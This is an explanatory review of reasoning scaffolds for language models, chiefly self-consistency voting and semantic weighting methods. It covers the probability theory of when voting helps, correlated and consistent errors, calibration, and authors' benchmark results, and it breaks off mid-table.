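# Semantic and self-consistency frameworks for language model reasoning: what they claim and how they are tested

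## What the frameworks are and what they promise

A reasoning scaffold is any procedure or prompt text meant to improve a large language model's reasoning without changing the model itself. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that continues the text a user gives it. Its developers build it by fitting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to a very large body of text. Changing the weights takes hardware and access that most users lack, but a scaffold only requires sending the model text and reading its output, so anyone who can use the model can build one. Some scaffolds put the same question to the model forty times and count the answers. Others have the model criticise its own draft, or add pages of instructions about careful thinking before every question. Their developers usually promise some mix of more correct answers, answers that agree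 with each other, and reliable statements of confidence.

### How a model produces text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and the chosen token joins the text. Then the computation runs again for the next one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the pick. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

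p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service program has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
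| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same at every temperature, but the model picks the highest-scoring token about 87% of the time at the lowest of these temperatures and less than half the time at the highest. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge at a single word and end with different answers.

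At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the top-scoring token each time (greedy decoding). The output often varies between runs, even though this method should make it repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

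The cause is rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and a server's order of addition depends on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens nearly tie, the last digits determine which one the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed version took 42 seconds against the usual 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same behaviour still occurring in November 2026. Some providers also no longer let users set the temperature. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, did not allow it. Anyone who tests a scaffold therefore has to run it more than once, because a single run mixes the scaffold's effect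 with luck.

### Chains of thought and the egg problem

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With only eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best score at the time on a set of school word problems. An instruction as short as "think step by step" can have a similar effect. Since late 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write a long chain by default. Rounding differences can grow more over a long chain, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the repeatability problem especially pronounced in these models.

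Reasoning chains help because the model computes each step from text that includes the steps it has already written, so a hard problem turns into several easier ones. But in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) doubt that the written steps match the computation that produced the answer.

The standard illustration comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? The correct answer is $18. One chain gets there and one doesn't:

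- Right: Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. That leaves 16 − 7 = 9. She makes 9 × $2 = $18.
- Wrong: Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. She makes 7 × $2 = $14.

The wrong chain multiplies the price by the number of eggs Janet used instead of the number she had left, though its arithmetic is correct. A Google model with 137 billion parameters gave this same wrong answer under greedy decoding. Five sampled chains from the same model ended in $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18. The $26 chain set up 16 − 4 − 3 correctly but evaluated it as 13. Taking the most common final answer gives $18, which three of the five chains reached.

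Self-consistency, a method named by Wang and colleagues, samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, ignoring the working. They hypothesize that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. In their best-known result, a vote over 40 chains raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

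### The failures to be fixed

The egg example shows instability because five runs gave three different answers. A user who asks once gets one of them, with no sign of whether it is correct.

Contradictions are harder to spot, because each answer can look fine until it is compared with another. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models to be self-consistent. One of their examples is a model whose answer changes when the user mentions a personal belief unrelated to the question. In another, a model that has learned that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period.

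Errors can also travel along a chain of reasoning. In the reasoning traces examined for *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Some of that gap may reflect position, since later steps go wrong more often anyway. Planting an error is a cleaner test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports such a test, in which a language model sorted 21,238 continuations. The planted error carried through in 27.8% of cases, the model being tested corrected it in 26.9%, and it continued past the error without comment in 45.3%. Difficulty mattered a great deal. Among subjects with the same four-choice format, the share carried through ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of global facts.

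The last complaint is overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Many tests use verbalised confidence, a probability the model writes next to its answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence but got 84.3% right. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97.1% right, while Claude Fable 5 matched that accuracy with a confidence of only 89.3%. The quiz had just 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, and comparing average confidence with accuracy is a weak check of calibration. Still, a stated confidence of about 98% evidently corresponds to different levels of accuracy in different models.

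A model can also be poorly calibrated but still have good discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to settle, and then try them. Its probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled. Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

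### The families of scaffold

Most of what developers have proposed falls into a handful of families, and many products combine them.

- Voting samples several chains of thought and keeps the most common final answer.
- Grouping by meaning puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" together before any counting; semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this type, is low when nearly all sampled answers share one meaning and high when they spread over many.
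- Self-critique has the model reread its draft, list the faults and rewrite.
- Debate gives one question to several copies of a model, which read each other's answers and revise.
- Prompt files are documents of rules and procedures, sometimes many pages long, that a user pastes in ahead of the question.

Voting and grouping both include a step outside the model. This can be as simple as a tally, though sorting answers by meaning usually takes a second model. A prompt file has no such step. If it instructs the model to check every inference for contradictions, the only evidence of a check is more text from the same model. Self-critique has a similar weakness, since the model reviews its draft with the same knowledge it had when it made the mistake. Debate can also have this problem. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits exchanges between agents with exposing disagreement,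 but warns that correlated agents may share the same error, a risk that matters for debates between copies of one model because they are about as correlated as agents can be.

### Two meanings of self-consistency

The word "self-consistency" causes confusion in this literature because it names both a method and a property. Wang and colleagues use it for the voting procedure. Pres and colleagues use it for a property that a model has if, when two inputs are related in some way, its outputs are related in a matching way. For example, two wordings of a question should lead to equivalent answers, and a model should not judge both of two contradictory statements true. Clearer names are "self-consistency voting" for the method and "consistency" for the property, which covers agreement across repeated runs, across rewordings and between logically related questions.

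Giving a stable answer to one question and giving consistent answers to related questions are separate properties, and having one does not guarantee the other. A vote over forty samples makes the answer to a single question more stable, but it does not reconcile that answer with the answer to a related question, which is decided by a separate vote.

Nor does consistency amount to being right. Suppose a model gave these answers about Janet's ducks on every one of forty runs:

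Eggs sold per day: 7.
Daily income at $2 an egg: $14.

Both answers are wrong, even though they never vary and are perfectly consistent with each other. This is a consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all of its samples. Voting cannot remove it because the wrong answer wins the vote, and a scaffold that treats agreement as confidence will report 100% here. The scoring rule in Pres and colleagues also ignores correctness by design. It gives 0 to a consistent set of answers and −1 to an inconsistent one, whether or not the answers are true, so they would train for accuracy alongside it.

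### The benchmarks and the claims

Developers mostly test scaffolds on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and report the percentage correct. A few benchmarks appear often. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 problems from mathematics competitions. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, such as whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. MMLU contains four-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school to professional level.

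The form of a benchmark's answers matters, and so does its age. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that a multiple-choice answer is one letter, so checking whether two runs agree is trivial. With free text, checking agreement requires judging whether the answers mean the same thing. On a yes-or-no question, all chains that reach a wrong answer agree with each other, whereas the faulty chains in the egg problem split between $14 and $26. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, reports that current models score above 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark, which leaves a scaffold little room to show a gain.

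The frameworks promise three things. One is higher accuracy, meaning that a model with the scaffold answers more questions correctly than the same model without it. This claim is the easiest to measure, but gains in accuracy are also the easiest to attribute to the wrong cause. Anand and colleagues warn that they may come from the prompt, retrieved documents or the structure of one benchmark rather than from a general improvement in reasoning. A scaffold that makes forty calls to the model also has to be more accurate than other methods that use forty calls.

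Higher consistency means that answers agree more often across runs, rewordings and related questions. Agreement between repeated runs supports only the first part of that claim, and even a high count of agreements does not show that the answers are true.

Better calibration means that a model's stated confidence is closer to how often it is right. Testing this requires many questions with known answers and a record of the model's stated confidence in each answer. If a prompt file makes a model write "confidence: 85%" after every answer, testers have to compare those answers with the answer key to see whether about 85% of them were right.

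## What probability theory says about voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a jury's majority verdict is right if each juror decides independently and is right with the same probability. If we replace the jurors with samples from a language model, we can use the same calculation to find when self-consistency voting helps.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as yes and no, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. An odd number of samples, n, rules out ties. The majority is right if more than half of the samples are, and summing the chances of every such outcome gives

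P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of right samples and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With five samples and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five right samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683. With p = 0.4 the sum is 0.317. The vote therefore costs 8.3 points at p = 0.4, exactly as much as it gains at p = 0.6.

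Adding samples makes both effects stronger. As n grows, the share of correct samples approaches p, so the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below it. If p is exactly one half, voting makes no difference. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) use the same binomial model to explain their cost comparison results.

How fast this happens depends on how far the right answer leads the runner-up. To be right 95% of the time, a vote needs about 65 samples at p = 0.6 but about 270 at p = 0.55. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves the general rule that the required number of samples grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of samples needed.

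### A test with easy and hard questions

The probability p belongs to one question, but a benchmark contains many questions of different difficulty. Take a test in which the model has p = 0.8 on half of the questions and p = 0.3 on the other half, again with two possible answers each:

| Samples | Easy half (p = 0.8) | Hard half (p = 0.3) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
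| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 54.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 51.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy rises a little, peaks at three samples and then falls below where it started. Two extra votes can only change the result if the count was one vote apart, and working through those cases shows that going from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1 samples changes accuracy by

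C(2m − 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^m · (2p − 1)

In the first step, accuracy rises by 9.6 points on the easy questions and falls by 8.4 points on the hard ones. The gains then shrink faster than the losses because p(1 − p) is smaller for the easy questions (0.16) than for the hard ones (0.21). In the second step, accuracy rises by 4.6 points on the easy questions and falls by 5.3 points on the hard ones.

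If every question on the test had p = 0.55, one sample would also score 55.0%, but five would score 59.3% and the limit would be 100%. A model's average accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict whether voting will help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), however, lists as a key property of voting that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. This holds for a single question with p above one half, but not for a test in general.

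Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out the general theory of such mixtures. Their formula for the best number of calls gives 2.98 for the test above, which agrees with the table. A companion theorem, as printed, implies that accuracy on this test should rise steadily, but its proof has an inequality reversed. The opposite pattern, in which accuracy falls at first and recovers later, is possible if the easy questions are only slightly easy and the hard ones are very hard.

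They also tested for the effect in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. On 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. On one example, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so voting made it more reliable. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote always fails. Chen and colleagues classed 53% of high-school physics questions as easy in this sense and 47% as hard, which is close to the half-and-half test. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but accuracy also fell at high sample counts in later tests on Gemini 2.5.

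Average accuracy can rise even when voting lowers accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because a question that a single sample gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to 60 if the right answer is the most common one. The count of harmed questions overstates the damage because it includes very small drops, and Llama was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

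### More than two answers

With several possible wrong answers, the right one can win with much less than half of the votes. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right 30% of the time with one sample, 34.2% with three and 43.4% with five, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. On a two-answer question with the same p = 0.3, accuracy is 16.3% with five samples and approaches zero. The vote converges on the most probable answer, so it converges on the right one only if that answer is more probable than each individual wrong answer.

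Voting accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore has a ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains a theorem that, as the number of samples increases, accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much voting gains when wrong answers are spread out. They used existing records of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answering each MATH-500 problem 256 times. The right answer took more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong, but with scattered errors. Voting therefore has an advantage on tests like GSM8K that it lacks on yes-or-no tests, where there is only one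 possible wrong answer.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit. With few samples, the right answer can lose the vote even when it is the most probable one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over five samples with a single greedy answer on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, each at full and reduced numerical precision. In eight tests of 200 math problems each, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Most of the votes that replaced a right answer were close. In 80% to 90% of them, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, and in 42% to 67%, the right answer was among the five samples.

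Voting did better in seven of the eight tests, by 1.5 to 7 points. In the eighth it did 3 points worse, but that was a single run in which voting spoiled 14 problems and corrected 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The thin margins are better evidence than the net loss because they appeared across all the models.

### Shared mistakes

Condorcet showed that a large jury's majority verdict is almost certain to be right if its members err independently and are each right more often than not. Majority votes among samples from one language model are less reliable because the samples share mistakes. In the half-and-half test above, a sample is wrong 45% of the time on average. If errors were unrelated, two samples for the same question would both be wrong about 20% of the time. They are both wrong 26.5% of the time because the same questions are hard for both.

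The samples do not influence each other, though. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate sessions of 256 samples on each problem. After accounting for each problem's difficulty, they found that the remaining correlation between samples was only about 0.0007. Sampling a model is therefore like tossing a biased coin. Taking more samples reduces random variation but does not change any preference the model has for a wrong answer.

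Differences in difficulty also limit what repeated sampling can tell a tester about a model's overall accuracy. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples of the same question, n samples per question carry as much information about the benchmark average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.47 for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, so 10,000 samples per question are worth only about two. Someone who wants a more precise score should add questions instead.

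### Consistent errors in larger and reasoning models

Consistent errors are the extreme case of shared mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often they occur in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. They called an error consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 further samples had the same meaning. Other errors were much less frequent in the larger models, but consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, which left fewer errors that voting could correct.

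None of the nine was a reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to those. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied reasoning directly with Qwen3, an open model whose long reasoning can be on or off with the same weights. This removes the differences in training that would confuse a comparison between two separate models. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide,

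C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples, n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all wrong answers. If four chains in the egg problem ended in $14 and one in $26, C would be 12/20, or 0.6.

With eight samples per question, C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 in the larger model. C was also higher on the questions that both settings failed at least twice, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. Using the same questions for both settings matters because reasoning also reduces the number of errors, and the questions a model still fails could be harder.

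This would hurt voting on its own, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The model got fewer questions wrong but repeated the same wrong answer more often on those it still missed, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both in the study's four reasoning models and in its four others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, so they gained 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. Together, the two studies suggest that better models gain less from voting, partly because they make fewer errors and partly because their remaining errors are more uniform, though neither study included the largest commercial models.

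### Errors shared between models

Letting different models vote can correct for one model's preference for a wrong answer, but only to the extent that the models' preferences differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. In a second set of 349 models, most of whose questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

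Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a consistent error. But Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions where Qwen made a consistent error, including any that the much larger Llama model answered correctly or got wrong only some of the time. Open questions also have more possible wrong answers than four-option questions. A second model can therefore catch many of the first model's consistent errors, but when both are wrong, they will often give the same wrong answer.

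Mixing models in a vote has a small measured benefit. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) compared splitting about 40 samples between several models with drawing them all from one. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% beat the vote of their own best member. The average improvement in accuracy was 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the median member. A user who doesn't know which model is best for a task would see a gain closer to 3.7%. The teams were chosen to be well matched, so an arbitrary mixture may do worse.

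*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports on 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others. In some cases the models agreed because the test question was flawed.

### Having any one sample right

Voting has to return a single answer. A more generous measure, usually called coverage or pass@n, counts a question as solved if at least one of the n samples is right. For one question with independent samples its value is

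1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one of n samples is right never falls as n grows, and it tends to 1 for any p above zero. On the half-and-half test, five samples contain at least one right answer 91.6% of the time, but the vote is right only 55.3% of the time.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, followed both measures to very high sample counts. On 128 competition math problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best improvement from voting or from a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick found the same gap on other tests:

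| Test and model | At least one sample right | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, 10,000 samples | 100% | 87% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B, 256 samples | 88% | 45% |

On MATH-500 the vote had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples.

Coverage is only useful if there is a way to recognise the right sample. Tests can do this in programming, and proof checkers can do it in formal mathematics. When Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 attempt repairs to real software and used test suites to check them, the share of problems solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. Without one, high coverage may only reflect guessing, since ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

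### Whether a model meets the condition

The theorems show that voting helps only when the model's most common answer is the right one. They can't show whether this is true for a given model and question. Sampling reveals which answer is most common, but verifying that answer requires an answer key or some other outside check.

In Bahuguna's tests, strong agreement among samples was a poor guide to whether the vote could be trusted. Even in the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Bahuguna also tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise used the full vote of 64. For Qwen, this rule saved samples but did not improve accuracy, scoring 36.8% against 36.9% for always using 64. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for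 each question would have scored up to 48.6%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the choice was made and scored on the same samples.

Weighting the votes by confidence has a similar problem. A theorem in *Inference Scaling Laws* implies that weighting votes with a reward model raises the limit if the model scores right solutions higher than wrong ones on average. But a reward model adds information from its own training. Althoubi tested weights computed from the answering model's own output, such as token probabilities or chain length. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none beat the plain vote by more than chance would explain. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

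## Authors' own benchmark results for voting and semantic methods

The inventors of each method ran the first tests of voting and its successors on real models, and they chose the models, benchmarks and baselines themselves.

### Voting over forty chains

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency voting on Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM and on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The models had between 20 billion and 540 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, sampled 40 chains at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, extracted the text after "The answer is" from each chain, and chose the most common answer. They did this ten times and averaged the results. Their headline results mainly compare this 40-chain vote with a single greedy chain from the same prompt.

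| Model | GSM8K, one chain → vote | StrategyQA, one chain → vote | Joining the last letters of four words, one chain → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20B) | 4.1% → 7.3% | 53.3% → 54.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| LaMDA (137B) | 17.1% → 27.7% | 65.4% → 67.8% | 8.2% → 8.2% |
| GPT-3, older version | 14.6% → 23.4% | 56.7% → 61.7% | 7.8% → 10.0% |
| GPT-3, newer version | 60.1% → 78.0% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 70.4% → 73.4% |
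| PaLM (540B) | 56.5% → 74.4% | 75.3% → 81.6% | 65.8% → 70.8% |

Voting beat the single chain in 58 of the 60 combinations of model version and test, and tied in the other two. The size of the gain fits the theory that voting helps more when wrong answers can differ from one another. For LaMDA, voting added 10.6 points on GSM8K but only 2.4 on StrategyQA, where the questions are yes-or-no. UL2 could not do the letter task at all, so there were no correct answers for voting to select.

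Wang and colleagues also checked whether some chains deserve more weight than others. They weighted each chain by

exp( (1/K) · Σ log P(t_k) )

where K is the number of tokens in the chain and P(t_k) is the probability of the k-th token given the text before it. This is a kind of average probability per token. On GSM8K with PaLM, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain vote 74.4%. The weights made no difference because they were nearly equal for all chains. Without the division by K, every extra token shrinks a chain's weight, so short chains dominate, and accuracy fell to 59.9%. The most telling variant divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which removes the count. It scored 22.1%. Nearly all of the useful information was in the count.

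In a few smaller comparisons, the baseline had as many attempts as the vote. On LaMDA, a vote over 40 greedy answers, each produced with the worked examples in a different order, scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled chains. On the older GPT-3, sampling equally many chains but keeping only the most probable one gave a much smaller gain than voting. On UL2, the baseline was beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel. With ten beams it scored 16.1% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, while a vote over ten samples scored 25.3%. On an easier arithmetic set the two were nearly level, at 11.3% and 12.3%. So the benefit doesn't come from extra calls alone, though none of these comparisons used the strongest models.

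Voting also made up for a bad prompt. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones, LaMDA's single-chain score on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 chains still reached 23.4%. They suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains to save compute, since these usually provide most of the gain.

Experiments run by a method's inventors can establish that a gain is possible with those models, prompts and questions. They are a poor guide to how large the gain would be for anyone else, because the inventors also write the prompts, tune the settings and decide which results to publish. Wang and colleagues limited their own choices somewhat by reusing prompts Wei and colleagues had published, and they found gains on every model they tested. Some later methods have much less evidence to support them.

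### Answers too long to count

A plain vote works only if answers that mean the same thing are written the same way. Answers like "18" or "(b)" meet this condition, but two good summaries of one article, or two correct programs, will almost never match word for word, so every answer gets one vote and none wins. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers for this reason, and noted that it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

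Universal self-consistency is a 2023 method from a team that included two of the inventors of voting. It puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the rest. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested it as a rival to their own method, with ten samples per question. These are average accuracies over six short-answer benchmarks, where a plain vote is also possible:

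| Model | One answer | Plain vote | Universal | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |

Asking the model to find the most typical answer worked less well than counting, especially with the small Llama. One reason is that the model often misjudged which answer was most common. On short answers, it picked a member of the largest group only 88.2% of the time. It sometimes scored well anyway because it occasionally graded the answers instead of finding a consensus, and chose a correct answer that most of the samples disagreed with. Oh and Lee had little reason to optimize a competing method, so these figures may understate its performance.

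Their own method, latent self-consistency, works with vectors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, constructed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. After the model finishes an answer, the software appends six special tokens, and the model's internal values for those tokens, averaged, become the answer's embedding. Oh and Lee trained only these six tokens and left the rest of the model as it was. The training pulled together the embeddings of chains that reach the same answer and pushed apart those that don't. To choose among N answers, the method scores each one by

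w_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ exp(S_ij / 0.5), summed over all j other than i

where S_ij is the cosine similarity between answers i and j. This is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The exponential favours close matches. A similarity of 1 contributes 7.4, a similarity of 0.5 contributes 2.7, and a similarity of 0 contributes 1. An answer with a few near-twins therefore beats one that vaguely resembles everything. The extra computation took at most 0.9% more time, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

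Oh and Lee's method matched plain voting on short answers. A refined version, which estimates the size of the largest group before scoring, averaged 77.3% over the three models, the same as plain voting. The result is respectable, since the method also handles long answers, but Oh and Lee say in their abstract that it surpasses plain voting on average.

On long answers, the gains over a single answer were modest and uneven. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, latent self-consistency raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 54.5% to 57.9% but did not change Llama-3.3-70B's score of 82.3%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, universal self-consistency scored 50.6% with the 70B model and the better of the two latent versions scored 49.3%, although Oh and Lee write that their latent method had the highest scores on that test. With Qwen3-8B, at least one competing method beat both latent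 versions on each of the four coding tests.

### Weighting chains by their meaning

Latent self-consistency uses embeddings to find the most common answer. Knappe, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Self-Consistency*, use embeddings to weight the votes. They argue that a reasoning chain close in meaning to the others is more likely to be sound, so its answer should count for more.

The procedure starts with ten chains sampled at a temperature of 0.8. A small separate language model turns each whole chain into one embedding, v_i. Knappe and colleagues used SciBERT, trained on scientific papers, for mathematics and the general-purpose RoBERTa for StrategyQA. They then tried two ways of computing weights. Centroid weighting finds the average embedding and weights each chain by how near it lies:

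c = (1/N) Σ v_i

w_i = (Σ_j d_j) / d_i

where d_i is the distance from v_i to c. Cosine weighting (they call it semantic consensus weighting) adds up each chain's similarity to all the chains:

S_i = Σ_j (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

In both cases, the answer with the largest total weight wins.

Suppose three chains in the egg problem end in $14 and two in $18. The $14 chains are each at distance 2 from the centroid, and the $18 chains are each at distance 1. The distances sum to 8, so each $14 chain has weight 4 and each $18 chain has weight 8. The right answer, $18, wins by 16 to 12 even though fewer chains reached it. But if the three chains had ended in $18 and the two in $14, the same rule would have overturned a correct majority. The method helps only if right chains resemble the others more than wrong chains do, which has to be tested.

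Knappe and colleagues tested it with five models on AQuA-RAT (254 questions), SVAMP (1,000 short arithmetic problems) and StrategyQA (687 questions). Unlike Wang and colleagues' main baseline, theirs was a plain vote over the same number of chains, which is a fairer comparison. The table gives the change from the plain vote in percentage points:

| Dataset and weighting | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | Average |
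|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT, centroid | −0.20 | +3.40 | +8.60 | +0.78 | −0.39 | +2.44 |
| AQuA-RAT, cosine | +0.20 | +4.20 | +6.00 | +2.20 | +3.11 | +3.14 |
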